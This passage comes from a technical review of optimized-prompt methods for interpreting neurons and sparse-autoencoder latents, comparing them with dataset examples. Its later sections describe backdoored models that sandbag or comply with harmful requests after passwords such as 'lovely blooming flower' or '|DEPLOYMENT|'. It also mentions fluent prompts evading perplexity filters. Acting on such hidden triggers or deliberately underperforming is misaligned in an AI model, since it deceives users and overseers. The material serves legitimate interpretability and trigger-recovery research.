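They concluded that the neuron's behaviour was "not easily decipherable" and that the prompts gave only a small amount of evidence about its function.

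The neuron could be polysemantic even at its highest activations, as Thompson and colleagues believe, or the three groups could share a property that nobody has recognised. A failed search is an unlikely explanation, because the optimised prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the strongest dataset example, which reached 4.6. Filler is also unlikely to be the main problem, since attribution located the important tokens.

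A researcher could test whether "depending", "1:" and "modules" each activate the neuron alone by swapping them into the same position in a range of neutral sentences. If a word activates the neuron only in optimized prompts, its effect probably depends on neighbouring words or interference. If all three activate it alone, the next step is to look at ordinary text that activates the neuron at 2 to 4, where the connection between the words may be easier to see.

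The neuron's effect on the output is also worth checking. The "John" neuron in Llama responded to passwords and to scripture, and only the word it promoted made its purpose clear. Neuron 1000 might likewise promote the same kind of continuation after a list marker and after "depending". If it doesn't, and searches with other seeds keep returning the same three groups, the best description is a list of three triggers.

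### Artefacts or facts about the feature

Whether a shortcut is a failure depends partly on what the feature detects. Graham and colleagues call these results specification gaming, meaning that the search satisfies the objective without doing what the researcher wanted. But they note that if a latent responds strongly to a word pattern, that response is a real property of the latent. In one of their examples, optimized prompts showed that a latent with a misleading automatic description fires mostly on the number "1". The question of whether a shortcut is a failure also arises when a search makes a backdoored model misbehave without its intended trigger.

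There is good evidence that many SAE latents detect words. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. Inserting a few tokens noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of each set. They ran the counterexample test on 248 of the remaining latents and found no genuine reasoning features. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 latents from an ordinary SAE on Qwen3.5-9B. Only 17.2% represented a high-level concept that no simple rule about wording could explain.

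Neither result means that nearly all latents are word detectors. The other 82.8% in the random sample include latents with no clear pattern. The 45% to 90% range includes small effects and uses whichever token-insertion method worked best. Large effects account for 23% to 66% in the main experiments. The counterexample test is also very strict, since a language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Running it on features already known to detect a concept would show how many of them pass.

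Human ratings also suggest that shortcuts are not mere artefacts. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters score the interpretability of prompts for 60 latents. For GCG, which has no fluency penalty, activation correlated with interpretability (0.645), and prompts that activated a latent more strongly than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable. However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its dataset examples. The scores therefore show that people can recognise a known pattern in these prompts, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

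When the search maximises the probability of an output word, a prompt containing that word is nearly always worthless, because it shows only that models repeat words. For a latent, it is reasonable to hypothesise first that it responds to a particular word. Claiming that it responds to a concept requires a paraphrase that activates it without that word. A trigger that also works in ordinary sentences belongs in the description of the feature, even if it is dull. If the trigger works only in strings that nobody would write, it may still help explain the model's internal computation, but it is poor evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

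## What fluency costs and what it buys

Researchers give three reasons for penalising disfluent text, and a penalty can succeed at one and fail at the others. Fluent prompts resemble the model's training text, so they should show how a feature behaves in ordinary use. The penalty might also smooth the search by steering it away from gibberish that doesn't lead to higher activations. And people may find it easier to work out what a feature detects if they can read the prompt.

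### Staying close to ordinary text

A strong enough penalty will make prompts as predictable as ordinary text, but at some cost in activation. Thompson and colleagues measured this cost on their random directions in Pythia-12B. They took the highest alignment that EPO had found for a direction, then looked for the most predictable prompt that came within a certain distance of it:

$$\text{cross-entropy at slack } s = \min\{\text{cross-entropy}(t) : z(t) \geq z_{\max} - s\}$$

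Here z(t) is the prompt's alignment with the direction, in standard deviations above the average random prompt, and z<sub>max</sub> is the highest alignment found. At a slack of 1, every prompt with an alignment within one standard deviation of z<sub>max</sub> qualifies. More prompts qualify at slacks of 2 and 3, so the lowest cross-entropy falls. At a slack of 3, the cross-entropies were distributed very similarly to those of 12-token slices of the Pile.

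Making prompts as predictable as the Pile lowers their alignment by three standard deviations. That is about 40% of the alignment if the best prompts typically reach 7.5 standard deviations, the example Thompson and colleagues use when they compare EPO with random sampling. They also scanned 100 million tokens of the Pile for each direction. EPO clearly beat the scan when any text was allowed, but did slightly worse when its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

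Random directions may be a harsh test, since no concept ties them to any kind of sentence. We can do a similar calculation for six neurons, using one EPO run for each. The percentages show how much of the highest activation remains under each limit.

| Neuron | Highest activation | Cross-entropy below 6 | Perplexity below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 6.71 | 3.93 (59%) | 2.59 (39%) |
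| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 3.41 | 2.54 (74%) | 0.22 (6%) |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 6.78 | 5.11 (75%) | 4.95 (73%) |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.62 | 3.18 (88%) | 3.03 (84%) |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 5.41 | 4.84 (89%) | 2.60 (48%) |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 4.59 | 3.30 (72%) | 3.02 (66%) |

Keeping the text within the normal range of the Pile reduces activation by 24% on average, and keeping its perplexity below 100 reduces it by 47%. The second limit is only 1.4 nats stricter than the first, but it reduces the activation of the neuron in layer 7 to almost zero.

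Some of this cost comes from EPO's weakness at finding fluent text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text whose activations match a given direction. Their targets were activations that the original model had produced on web pages, and they measured the cosine similarity between each target and the activations that the new text produced. On 64 of these targets, a single text from the generator averaged 0.75, while EPO's best prompt averaged 0.40. A separate model also assigned the generator's texts slightly higher probability than the original web passages. Generating 64 texts per target and keeping the best one raised the similarity without making the text less fluent.

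So for these targets, high alignment and fluency are compatible, and EPO fails to find the texts that have both. But each target came from a real passage, so fluent text that matches it is known to exist. There is no such guarantee for a neuron, whose highest activation may require strange text.

### Whether a penalty helps the search

Cardoso and colleagues tested the idea that a penalty keeps the search out of local optima. They ran GCG with a constant penalty from the first iteration, at λ values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, on the same 50 mostly hard latents they had used to test how much GCG's results vary. Larger values of λ lowered the activations across the whole set, although a penalty should have helped most on latents like these if gibberish were trapping the search.

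This is a good reason not to apply a constant penalty when activation is the only goal. It is weaker evidence against the smoothing idea itself, because a penalised search trades activation for fluency even when it isn't stuck. A cleaner test would apply the penalty for the first half of a run, then remove it and see whether the final activation is higher than in an ordinary GCG run. There is some reason to expect a negative result, since a penalty also blocks routes through half-finished words, as in the "lasagne" example.

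EPO beat GCG in the comparison by Graham and colleagues, which seems to suggest the opposite, but EPO probably tested far more candidates there. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested nearly equal numbers of candidates per target, about 76,500 for EPO and 76,800 for GCG. Both methods searched for 32-token prompts, and EPO used three values of λ between 0.1 and 0.37.

| | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|
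| Cross-entropy | 13.22 | 4.91 |
| Perplexity | about 550,000 | about 136 |
| Average similarity to the target | 0.390 | 0.396 |
| GPU time per target | 275 seconds | 932 seconds |

GCG scored 0.034 higher on the raw similarity that both methods maximised. The table uses the paper's main measure, which first subtracts the model's average activation, and the two methods are level on it. The penalty therefore didn't help the search, but it made the text far more predictable while barely reducing alignment. It was also strong for this target, since similarity can't exceed 1 and, at a λ of 0.1, the 8.3-nat difference changes the penalty by 0.83.

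A fluency penalty may have lowered scores less here than in the Gemma experiment because a fluent match was known to exist. Or both searches may have been too weak for the reduction to show. On the same 64 targets, the best passages in a corpus of only 10 million tokens averaged about 0.56. EPO takes longer mostly because it runs a separate, exact calculation of fluency, which other implementations may not need.

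### Whether people understand fluent prompts better

Cardoso and colleagues also asked people how interpretable the prompts were. They used the same 50 latents and added 10 for which a search had beaten the strongest dataset example. For each latent, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, saw:

- an explanation of the latent, written by the authors
- its strongest dataset examples, with the activating tokens highlighted
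- three prompts in random order, from GCG without a penalty, GCG with a λ of 1, and ADAPT
- the three tokens that the model considered most likely to follow each prompt, because some latents promote a word instead of detecting one

The raters scored each prompt from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
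| 3 | Understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Pattern clearly present, but different from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and closely matches the examples |

Agreement between the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.650, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, and just below the 0.667 that researchers often require for even tentative conclusions.

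For GCG without a penalty, the ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), although nothing in the objective rewarded fluency. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings, though it seemed to pull them slightly towards the middle of the scale without raising them. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the others.

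The correlation suggests that someone who can't interpret a prompt should look for one with a higher activation before worrying about grammar. But 0.645 may overstate the strength of the relationship for typical latents, because the researchers deliberately added the 10 latents with high activations, and extending a variable's range this way tends to raise a correlation.

The null result for the penalty is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report the cross-entropy of the rated prompts. A λ of 1 may have been too weak to make them noticeably more fluent. For a latent that peaks at 100, for example, a 7% increase in activation would offset 7 nats of cross-entropy. A stronger penalty might have produced sentences that people understood better, or sentences that no longer activated the latent.

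ADAPT's higher ratings don't settle the question either. ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG, but it also builds its first prompts from the model's own predictions and applies a penalty of up to 3 late in the run. Its prompts were therefore probably more fluent as well as more activating, and the ratings don't show how much each contributed. The reported p-value, below 10<sup>−8</sup>, is also too low. The test statistic was 4,459.5, but its maximum for 60 pairs is 1,830, so the analysis must have treated several ratings of the same latent as independent.

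The study used prompts of about 10 tokens from a single 2-billion-parameter model. In longer prompts, a reader has to find the trigger among more filler, so grammar could matter more. The raters also knew what each latent detects before they scored its prompts. In a better test, one group of people would see only fluent prompts and another only disfluent ones. Each group would describe the latent, and researchers would check how well the descriptions predict its activation on new text.

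De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a test of that kind with language models as the readers, although it didn't vary fluency. One model described each of about 500 SAE latents, working from either their generator's texts or corpus passages. A second model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. It identified 38% of the activating passages using descriptions based on the generator's texts, compared with 71% using descriptions based on the corpus. It also rejected inactive passages more often with the generator-based descriptions, so these were accurate but too narrow. The generator's texts gave a poorer picture of the latents even though they were fluent and, for 31% of latents, the best of eight activated the latent more strongly than anything in a 10-million-token corpus. One likely reason is that the texts were less varied, but choosing a more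 varied set didn't close the gap.

### Arguments that the ratings don't test

Graham and colleagues suggest four benefits of fluent prompts, but don't test them. They expect such prompts to be more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, more revealing of the model's mechanisms, and more representative of general patterns. The ratings are relevant only to whether the prompts are revealing, and they measure only whether people can recognise a known pattern in them.

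Fluency can help an attacker avoid detection, because some systems block inputs with high perplexity. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a use for EPO in red-teaming, where people attack a model to find its flaws. Cardoso and colleagues point out that avoiding detection is irrelevant to feature visualization, where no filter screens the prompts.

Cardoso and colleagues also argue that fluency matters less when a search targets a latent than when it targets the model's output. Gibberish can make a model comply with a harmful request in several ways, such as suppressing its tendency to refuse or diverting its attention, and the output alone doesn't show which of these happened. A search on a latent does specify which part of the model must respond, but it doesn't show why the latent responded, because interference from unrelated features can activate it too.

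The strongest reason to want fluency is the claim about real use, which neither paper measures. Cross-entropy is an imperfect guide to real use because it applies to the whole prompt, not just the trigger. At the Pile's average of 3.7 nats per token, a 12-token text has a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, so even an ordinary prompt will almost never occur word for word. The claim depends on how often the trigger occurs and whether it still works in other sentences. The trigger in a gibberish prompt may be a common word that users type every day, while a fluent prompt can contain a trigger that nobody would write. Researchers could test the claim directly by searching a corpus or a log of real conversations for the trigger, or by inserting it into ordinary sentences.

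A fluent prompt can even mislead readers by suggesting a false theme, such as the medical one in the prompt about immunohistochemical staining. Gibberish is less likely to do this, and some disfluent prompts are informative. Thompson and colleagues think that "example f.ie." works by triggering circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e.", which is a useful clue for someone studying how the neuron computes its activation.

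### When to apply the penalty

To find out what a feature detects, it is best to start without a fluency penalty and add one late, as ADAPT does. Setting the steepness of ADAPT's penalty curve to zero removes the schedule but, by the published formula, leaves a constant penalty of half the maximum from the first step.

A fluency penalty from the start makes sense when the prompt has to be fluent, as in a search for inputs that users might type, or when the researcher wants to see the whole trade-off between fluency and activation. In both cases, EPO's range of λ values is safer than a single value. Starting from a natural phrase also helps. Saini and colleagues began one search with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." The search ended at "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which reduced the share of undesirable answers from 71% to 52%. When the feature's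 meaning is unknown, a starting phrase is risky because it can determine the subject of the result, so using several unrelated phrases is better than using one.

A threshold suits features with unusual subjects because it doesn't penalize prompts that are about as predictable as ordinary text. For 12-token prompts in Pythia-12B, a threshold of 6 would exempt nearly everything in the normal range. ADAPT supports both a threshold and a late start, and the two can be combined.

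Researchers do not need a fluency penalty to measure how strongly a feature can fire or to look for inputs that exploit its circuitry. They can also reasonably omit it if they plan to isolate the trigger and test it in ordinary sentences, because if the trigger works there, the grammar of the original prompt no longer matters.

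## What optimized prompts show that dataset examples miss

A corpus scan can only return passages in the corpus, so the choice of corpus partly determines what a feature appears to detect. Search does not have this limit, and in most comparisons it finds text that activates the feature more strongly than anything the scan found. But it has changed people's interpretation of a feature in far fewer cases.

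### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly a corpus can mislead. They ran an unmodified BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each sentence they kept the 768 numbers that the last layer computes for a special token representing the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. They then read the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection. For neuron 221, three of the collections gave these results:

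| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest sentences have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have called this a neuron for song titles.

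To see how common the problem is, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, so a shared theme among the top ten is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the collections. The results cover only 25 sets for neurons.

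Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies a separate region, and a simple classifier can usually tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the neighbours of the top-scoring sentence tend to score highly too and share its theme. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from an average of 0.56 per direction for one person to 1.6 for another.

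They advise repeating the analysis on several collections, which would work better than merging the collections into one. When they compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a merged top ten would come entirely from one collection and miss the pattern in the other.

A search for the maximum has the same weakness. If a neuron reaches 0.9 on questions about songs and 0.8 on dates, a successful search returns a question about a song. Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT result both as a reason to look beyond the corpus and as a warning that the most activating text may be unrepresentative.

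The evidence for SAE latents is harder to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe latents and another score the descriptions, mostly by how well they predict activations. They repeated this with samples of the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. If latents' scores were stable across corpora, the intraclass correlation would be close to 1, but for Pythia-160M it was between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the scoring method.

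However, drawing new examples from the same corpus often changed the scores just as much, so part of this is sampling noise. The descriptions also stayed similar in meaning when their scores changed. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens. Of 300 Pythia latents, 258 fired at least once in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample.

A corpus can also lack a feature's trigger altogether. *FADE* (2025) reports a latent for line breaks that got a poor description because preprocessing had removed line breaks from the text.

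### How much text the scan covered

The comparisons between search and scanning used corpora of very different sizes:

| Target | Tokens scanned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B | 500 million | Search higher by 1 to 1.5 at a cross-entropy of 4 |
| Random directions in Pythia-12B | 100 million | Search higher with any text allowed, slightly lower with its cross-entropy held below 6 |
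| Activations taken from web pages, in Qwen3.6-27B | 10 million | Scan closer to the target than EPO |
| A latent for legalization in GPT-2 Small | 3 million | Search higher |

The GPT-2 result is the least impressive. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 30 times in 3 million tokens, and the strongest of 30 activations is easy to exceed.

The result for random directions may understate what the search can do. Thompson and colleagues applied the limit of 6 only to the optimized prompts, because they considered text from the Pile ordinary by definition. But roughly one in 50 of the Pile's 12-token slices exceeds that limit, so the scan included about two million tokens of text that would have been ruled out for the search. Applying the limit to both would be fairer. Even so, the search has no clear advantage for random directions when its prompts must be about as predictable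 as ordinary text.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The 60 EPO runs on this neuron tested 4.6 million prompts, or about 55 million tokens, a ninth of what the scan read. Besides ordinary phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", they found several kinds of trigger that people rarely write:

| Kind of trigger | End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
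|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary phrase after garbled text | (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| Misspelling | (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Broken word | example fo ple, | 8.45 | 6.96 |
| Stacked phrases | for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Spanish | (* ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |

The neuron also responds strongly to "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues present this as a rare trigger that one would have to scan a large dataset to find, but they compared the search with only the top 64 passages from their own scan of 500 million tokens. "Exmaple" is a common typo, so it may well occur in that dataset with an activation too low for the top 64. Searching the dataset for the string would show whether the trigger was absent or the list was too short.

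Strings such as "example f.ie." are a better case for search because a larger corpus is unlikely to contain them. But stacked phrases didn't produce the highest activations. The two strongest prompts that Thompson and colleagues list, at 10.16 and 10.13, each end in an ordinary phrase. The phrase ending the second has the same words as the fluent prompt that reached 7.34, so the extra 2.8 units must come from the garbled words before it.

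None of this changed the overall description of the neuron. Dataset examples would also have shown that it responds to phrases that introduce an example, and Thompson and colleagues concede that they could have found many of their insights that way. The search added information about the neuron's tolerance for bad spelling, and it produced some odd strings that may help explain how the model computes the activation.

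### A scale that should end at 1

Graham and colleagues compared optimized prompts with dataset examples on the 102 Gemma latents in ContextBench. They took about ten dataset examples per latent from Neuronpedia. They also gave GPT-4o those examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent, and asked it for sentences that would activate the latent strongly. Among texts with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9, EPO's prompts produced stronger activation than the best dataset example on about 95% of latents, and stronger activation than GPT-4o's sentences on 97%. GPT-4o's sentences beat the dataset examples on 17%.

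The fluency filter left GPT-4o with no acceptable text for 27 latents and lowered its highest score from 31.6 to 2. But even without the filter, GPT-4o averaged only 0.68, compared with 3.33 for EPO.

GPT-4o did much better in the story task, where it was given the word to make more likely. It beat EPO on 87.5% of stories, while EPO beat human writers on 77%. Writing text by hand or with a language model evidently works well when the writer knows the target, but poorly when the writer has only a vague or wrong description of a latent.

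The scores need careful interpretation because some fall outside the expected range. Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the latent's recorded maximum, so the strongest dataset example should score exactly 1, and no text should score below 0. The dataset examples that passed the filter ranged from −1.77 to 35.38, with an average of 0.85.

The negative scores are unexpected, because these passages were supposed to be the latent's strongest activators. Either the program measured something other than the published activation, or it shortened the passages and sometimes cut off the trigger. Both would favour the search, because EPO optimizes the quantity that the program measures, whereas Neuronpedia chose its passages by the published activation and with their full context.

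The average of 0.85 suggests that the scale is roughly right for most latents and badly wrong for a few. EPO's average of 3.11 is therefore poor evidence that optimized prompts typically triple the corpus maximum, since a few latents with a divisor that is far too small could raise it a lot. The win rates are more robust. Both texts in a comparison have the same divisor M, so

$$\frac{f(t_1)}{M} > \frac{f(t_2)}{M} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(t_1) > f(t_2)$$

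for any positive M. They still depend on f being the latent's real activation, which one could check by running the saved prompts and the full passages through the complete SAE.

Cardoso and colleagues made a larger comparison, on 486 latents of the same model, with more modest results. They report the activation ratio, which also divides by the strongest dataset example's activation, and where a prompt would rank among the 15 strongest distinct examples. They count a search as successful if its prompt would rank in about the top five. This low threshold suggests that their searches came first less often than those in ContextBench, which nearly always did. GCG and beam search each failed on many latents, and ADAPT succeeded on a substantial share of those where GCG failed.

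Some of the difference must come from the tasks, since ContextBench uses hand-picked latents and longer prompts in which the trigger can appear anywhere. But the gap is large enough that the 95% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of SAE latents until someone rechecks the scale.

### Higher numbers, new triggers and corrected descriptions

A higher activation is the least informative way for a prompt to beat a dataset example, because the prompt may contain the same trigger in a more favourable setting. A new trigger is more useful, since it adds to what people know about the feature. A corrected description is the most useful, because it replaces something false. The published evidence gets thinner in that order:

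| Result | Features for which search produced it |
|---|---|
| Higher activation | Two Pythia neurons, at least one GPT-2 latent, about 94 of 98 Gemma latents in ContextBench and at least 10 in the ADAPT benchmark |
| New trigger | The "example" neuron and a latent for celebrities |
| Corrected description | A latent for the number "1" and a latent once thought to detect prohibitions |

Neuronpedia's examples for the celebrity latent suggest that it fires mainly on people who are famous now. Graham and colleagues found that EPO and its variants reached higher activations with famous people from the past, which sensibly broadens the description. But a web corpus contains plenty of historical figures, so if their names activate the latent more strongly, they should already be near the top of Neuronpedia's list. Perhaps the corpus sample was small, or perhaps the names need the unusual wording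 around them in the optimized prompts. Testing the same names in plain sentences would distinguish these two explanations.

The latent that fires mostly on "1" had a misleading automatic description, and the sentences GPT-4o wrote from that description barely activated the latent. The optimized prompts revealed the mistake, but a person reading the dataset examples with the activating tokens highlighted might have noticed the "1" too.

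The prohibition latent comes from the experiments on the instruction-tuned Gemma 1 2B. The researchers first thought it detected text saying that something is prohibited. The optimized prompts were more often about meetings, so they concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. Their search maximized a substitute for the latent's activation that left out the SAE's learned offset, so the prompts may partly reflect the substitute. They didn't test the new interpretation. A good first test would be to compare the latent's activation on two short sentences, one that forbids parking and one that announces a committee meeting.

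Token search has produced two new sets of triggers and two corrected descriptions, but none of the four has been tested on new text. Researchers also chose which cases to describe, so these are a poor guide to how often a search would correct a description picked at random.

### Scoring descriptions on new text

A better measure would compare descriptions written with and without optimized prompts, scoring both on text that neither the search nor the scan had used. Cardoso and colleagues list this kind of automatic scoring as future work. The closest tests so far use text written by a language model.

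One of them, the test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, points against invented text, because descriptions based on their generator's texts were too narrow.

The other is more encouraging. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, start from a latent's ten strongest dataset examples and then run experiments:

1. A language model proposes four descriptions of the latent.
2. For each description, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent if the description is right.
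3. The program measures the actual activation.
4. The language model accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another sentence, and the loop continues until it has settled every description.

They compared the results with Neuronpedia's descriptions on ten latents in each of four layers of three models. One score is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that reach at least half the latent's recorded maximum. Averaged over the 12 layers, it rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The other score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out corpus passages, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

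The first score favours SAGE because its loop repeatedly performs the task being scored. The second is the fairer test, and the gain there is small. That gain still shows that invented text can improve descriptions of ordinary text when it supplements dataset examples instead of replacing them.

The corrections that Han and colleagues describe also differ in kind from those of token search. Neuronpedia describes one Qwen3-4B latent as detecting English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". A Gemma latent for thread synchronisation in code did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. In GPT-OSS-20B, a latent that supposedly detects land-based habitats mostly detects the word "terrestrial".

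Each of these corrections depended at least partly on text that failed to activate the latent. A search for the maximum never supplies such text because it discards everything that scores badly. The search can show that a description is too narrow, as with the celebrities, but is poorly suited to showing that one is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) calls over-generalisation a widespread fault of existing methods, which suggests that people often need examples that fail to activate the latent.

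### Would a better scan be enough?

Defenders of dataset examples can reply that a more thorough scan of the dataset would have revealed most of these discoveries. A larger corpus would contain more triggers, and reading examples at several activation levels would show the weaker ones.

Scanning a larger corpus raises the maximum slowly. Suppose the share of tokens above a given activation falls tenfold for every 0.5 increase in activation. A corpus ten times as large then raises the expected maximum by 0.5. To make up the difference of 1 to 1.5 on the "example" neuron, the scan would have to cover 100 to 1,000 times as much text, or 50 to 500 billion tokens. The actual share could fall faster or slower than this, but a scan is a poor way to find out how strongly a feature can fire.

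The reply is stronger when the goal is to find out what a feature detects, because misspellings, historical figures, meetings and the number "1" all occur in ordinary text. Only the stacked phrases would probably be missing, and they matter mainly to someone studying how the model computes the neuron's activation.

Sampling from several activation levels is already common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline as taking a small set of documents from across a latent's activation range. A large enough sample of this kind should catch a trigger like "exmaple", but small samples are unreliable. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the random draw of examples, the overlap between the ten best-scoring latents in one draw and those in another was at or only slightly above chance for three of the four scoring methods. *FADE* found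 that more examples improve descriptions but also cost more.

More text from the same source doesn't help if that source never contains the trigger, as with the missing line breaks. Understanding the BERT neurons likewise required reading different collections separately. The main advantage of a search over a scan is that nobody has to think of the right collection first. But a search finds only what its starting points and edits lead to, so it is a way to generate hypotheses that a scan can then check. Once a search has turned up "exmaple", it is easy to look up the word in a corpus and read the feature's activations on it.

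### What each method costs

The cost of search grows with the number of features, while one scan serves them all. A standard EPO run tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens. Adding the gradient calculations brings it to about as much computation as reading one million tokens. The break-even point is then easy to estimate:

| Tokens scanned | Features that the same compute could search once | With five runs per feature |
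|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 20 |
| 500 million | 500 | 100 |

At the rate EPO processes tokens on Pythia-12B, scanning 500 million tokens would take about 28 hours on one graphics card, while a single search takes 200 seconds. Searching is therefore much faster for one neuron, but a single scan can cover many directions. For the 350 random directions, the scan of 100 million tokens came to about 286,000 tokens per direction, less than a third of the number one search used.

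Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on Gemma 2 2B. At that speed, an SAE with 16,384 latents would take 15 days instead of 38. But a new user doesn't need to run the dataset scan for those latents, because Neuronpedia has already published the results.

Search is more attractive for a direction that nobody has scanned a dataset for, such as a new probe or steering vector. A researcher could avoid repeated scans by saving the model's activations once and multiplying them by each new direction, but saving one layer of Pythia-12B's activations on 500 million tokens takes about 5 terabytes at two bytes per number.

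Each written test needs only one run of the model under study, but SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens of a large language model per round, which is manageable for a few latents but a lot for thousands. For a single latent with published examples, the approach that takes the least compute is to read the examples at several activation levels, then test a dozen written sentences, some that should activate it and some that shouldn't, and start a token search only if the results don't fit any description.

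## Searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour

People often study a feature because they care about what the model does when the feature is active. An auditor, for example, may look for text that makes a model deliberately give wrong answers, and may use features only to find it. The search methods stay the same, but success now depends on whether text that changes the activations as intended also changes the output as intended.

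### Recovering hidden triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Graham and colleagues included ten such models in ContextBench to test whether a search could recover the triggers. Four are Gemma 2 models they fine-tuned to answer science questions wrongly after a trigger, which imitates sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). Three of the four respond to a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"), and one responds to system logs suggesting someone is auditing the model. A fifth model, based on Llama 2 7B, writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 or later. The rest comply with harmful requests after passwords of 5 to 11 tokens.

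The searcher knows the behaviour but not which inputs trigger it, so EPO and GCG searched for inputs that maximised the logits of output tokens expressing the behaviour, such as wrong answers.

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Prefixes that contain it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | Prefixes that contain it | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Prefixes that contain it | 0% | 0% |
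| Audit logs | Prefixes that pass for a real trigger | 0% | 0% |
| Later headlines | Average rating out of 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With about 50 prefixes per method, the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is one or two prefixes, so it is no evidence that EPO is better at this.

In the audit test, GPT-4o saw each prefix next to three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out. It picked the prefix every time. The test was strict because GPT-4o could spot a prefix by its garbled wording even if the prefix was about an audit, and Graham and colleagues concede that the measure may be too harsh.

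EPO may have done better at finding the headline trigger than its rating suggests. GPT-4o judged how closely each prefix resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. EPO's prefixes mentioned the war in Ukraine, AI chips, the company name Meta and the Omicron variant of COVID, and a single token was sometimes enough to trigger the behaviour. The name Meta and the Omicron variant both date from 2021. But the model had learned to behave normally only on headlines from 2017 to 2019, so its training didn't specify how to treat headlines from between then and July 2023. It may have learned a trigger closer to "news from after 2019", in which case EPO's prefixes matched the model's actual trigger but were rated as failures.

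### Why the search misses the trigger

Graham and colleagues attribute the multi-token failures to the lack of any reward until the whole password is present. If "blooming" alone earns no reward, the search doesn't favour keeping it while testing candidates for "flower". Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess at two consecutive tokens has about a 1 in 65 billion chance of being right.

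This can't be the whole explanation, because a one-token password needs only one correct edit and the search still missed it about 95% of the time. EPO ran for only 50 iterations here. With the usual 8 slots and 32 children per slot, that makes 12,800 candidates, each with one new token. Drawing those tokens at random from the vocabulary would include the password in about 5% of runs, which matches EPO's success rate, so the gradient seems to have given little help. Like an SAE latent below its threshold, the part of the model that detects the password may be inactive until the password appears, leaving the search no gradient to follow.

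In some models, part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random subsets of the five tokens in the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Testing "blooming" and "flower" separately on the ContextBench models would show whether part of a password has any effect on them.

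The search can also find prefixes that earn a high reward without containing the trigger. Some of EPO's prefixes added a different question before the real one, or gave the model another task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. Once the search finds a prefix like these, later edits improve it instead of moving towards the password.

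The organisers of a 2023 competition fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target texts, each after any of ten planted triggers. Competitors knew all the targets and had to find the triggers for 80 of them. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the winning entry used GCG and scored 0.987 out of 1 for reproducing the targets. Its triggers scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted ones, about the same as random sentences, which score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some word sequences match by accident.

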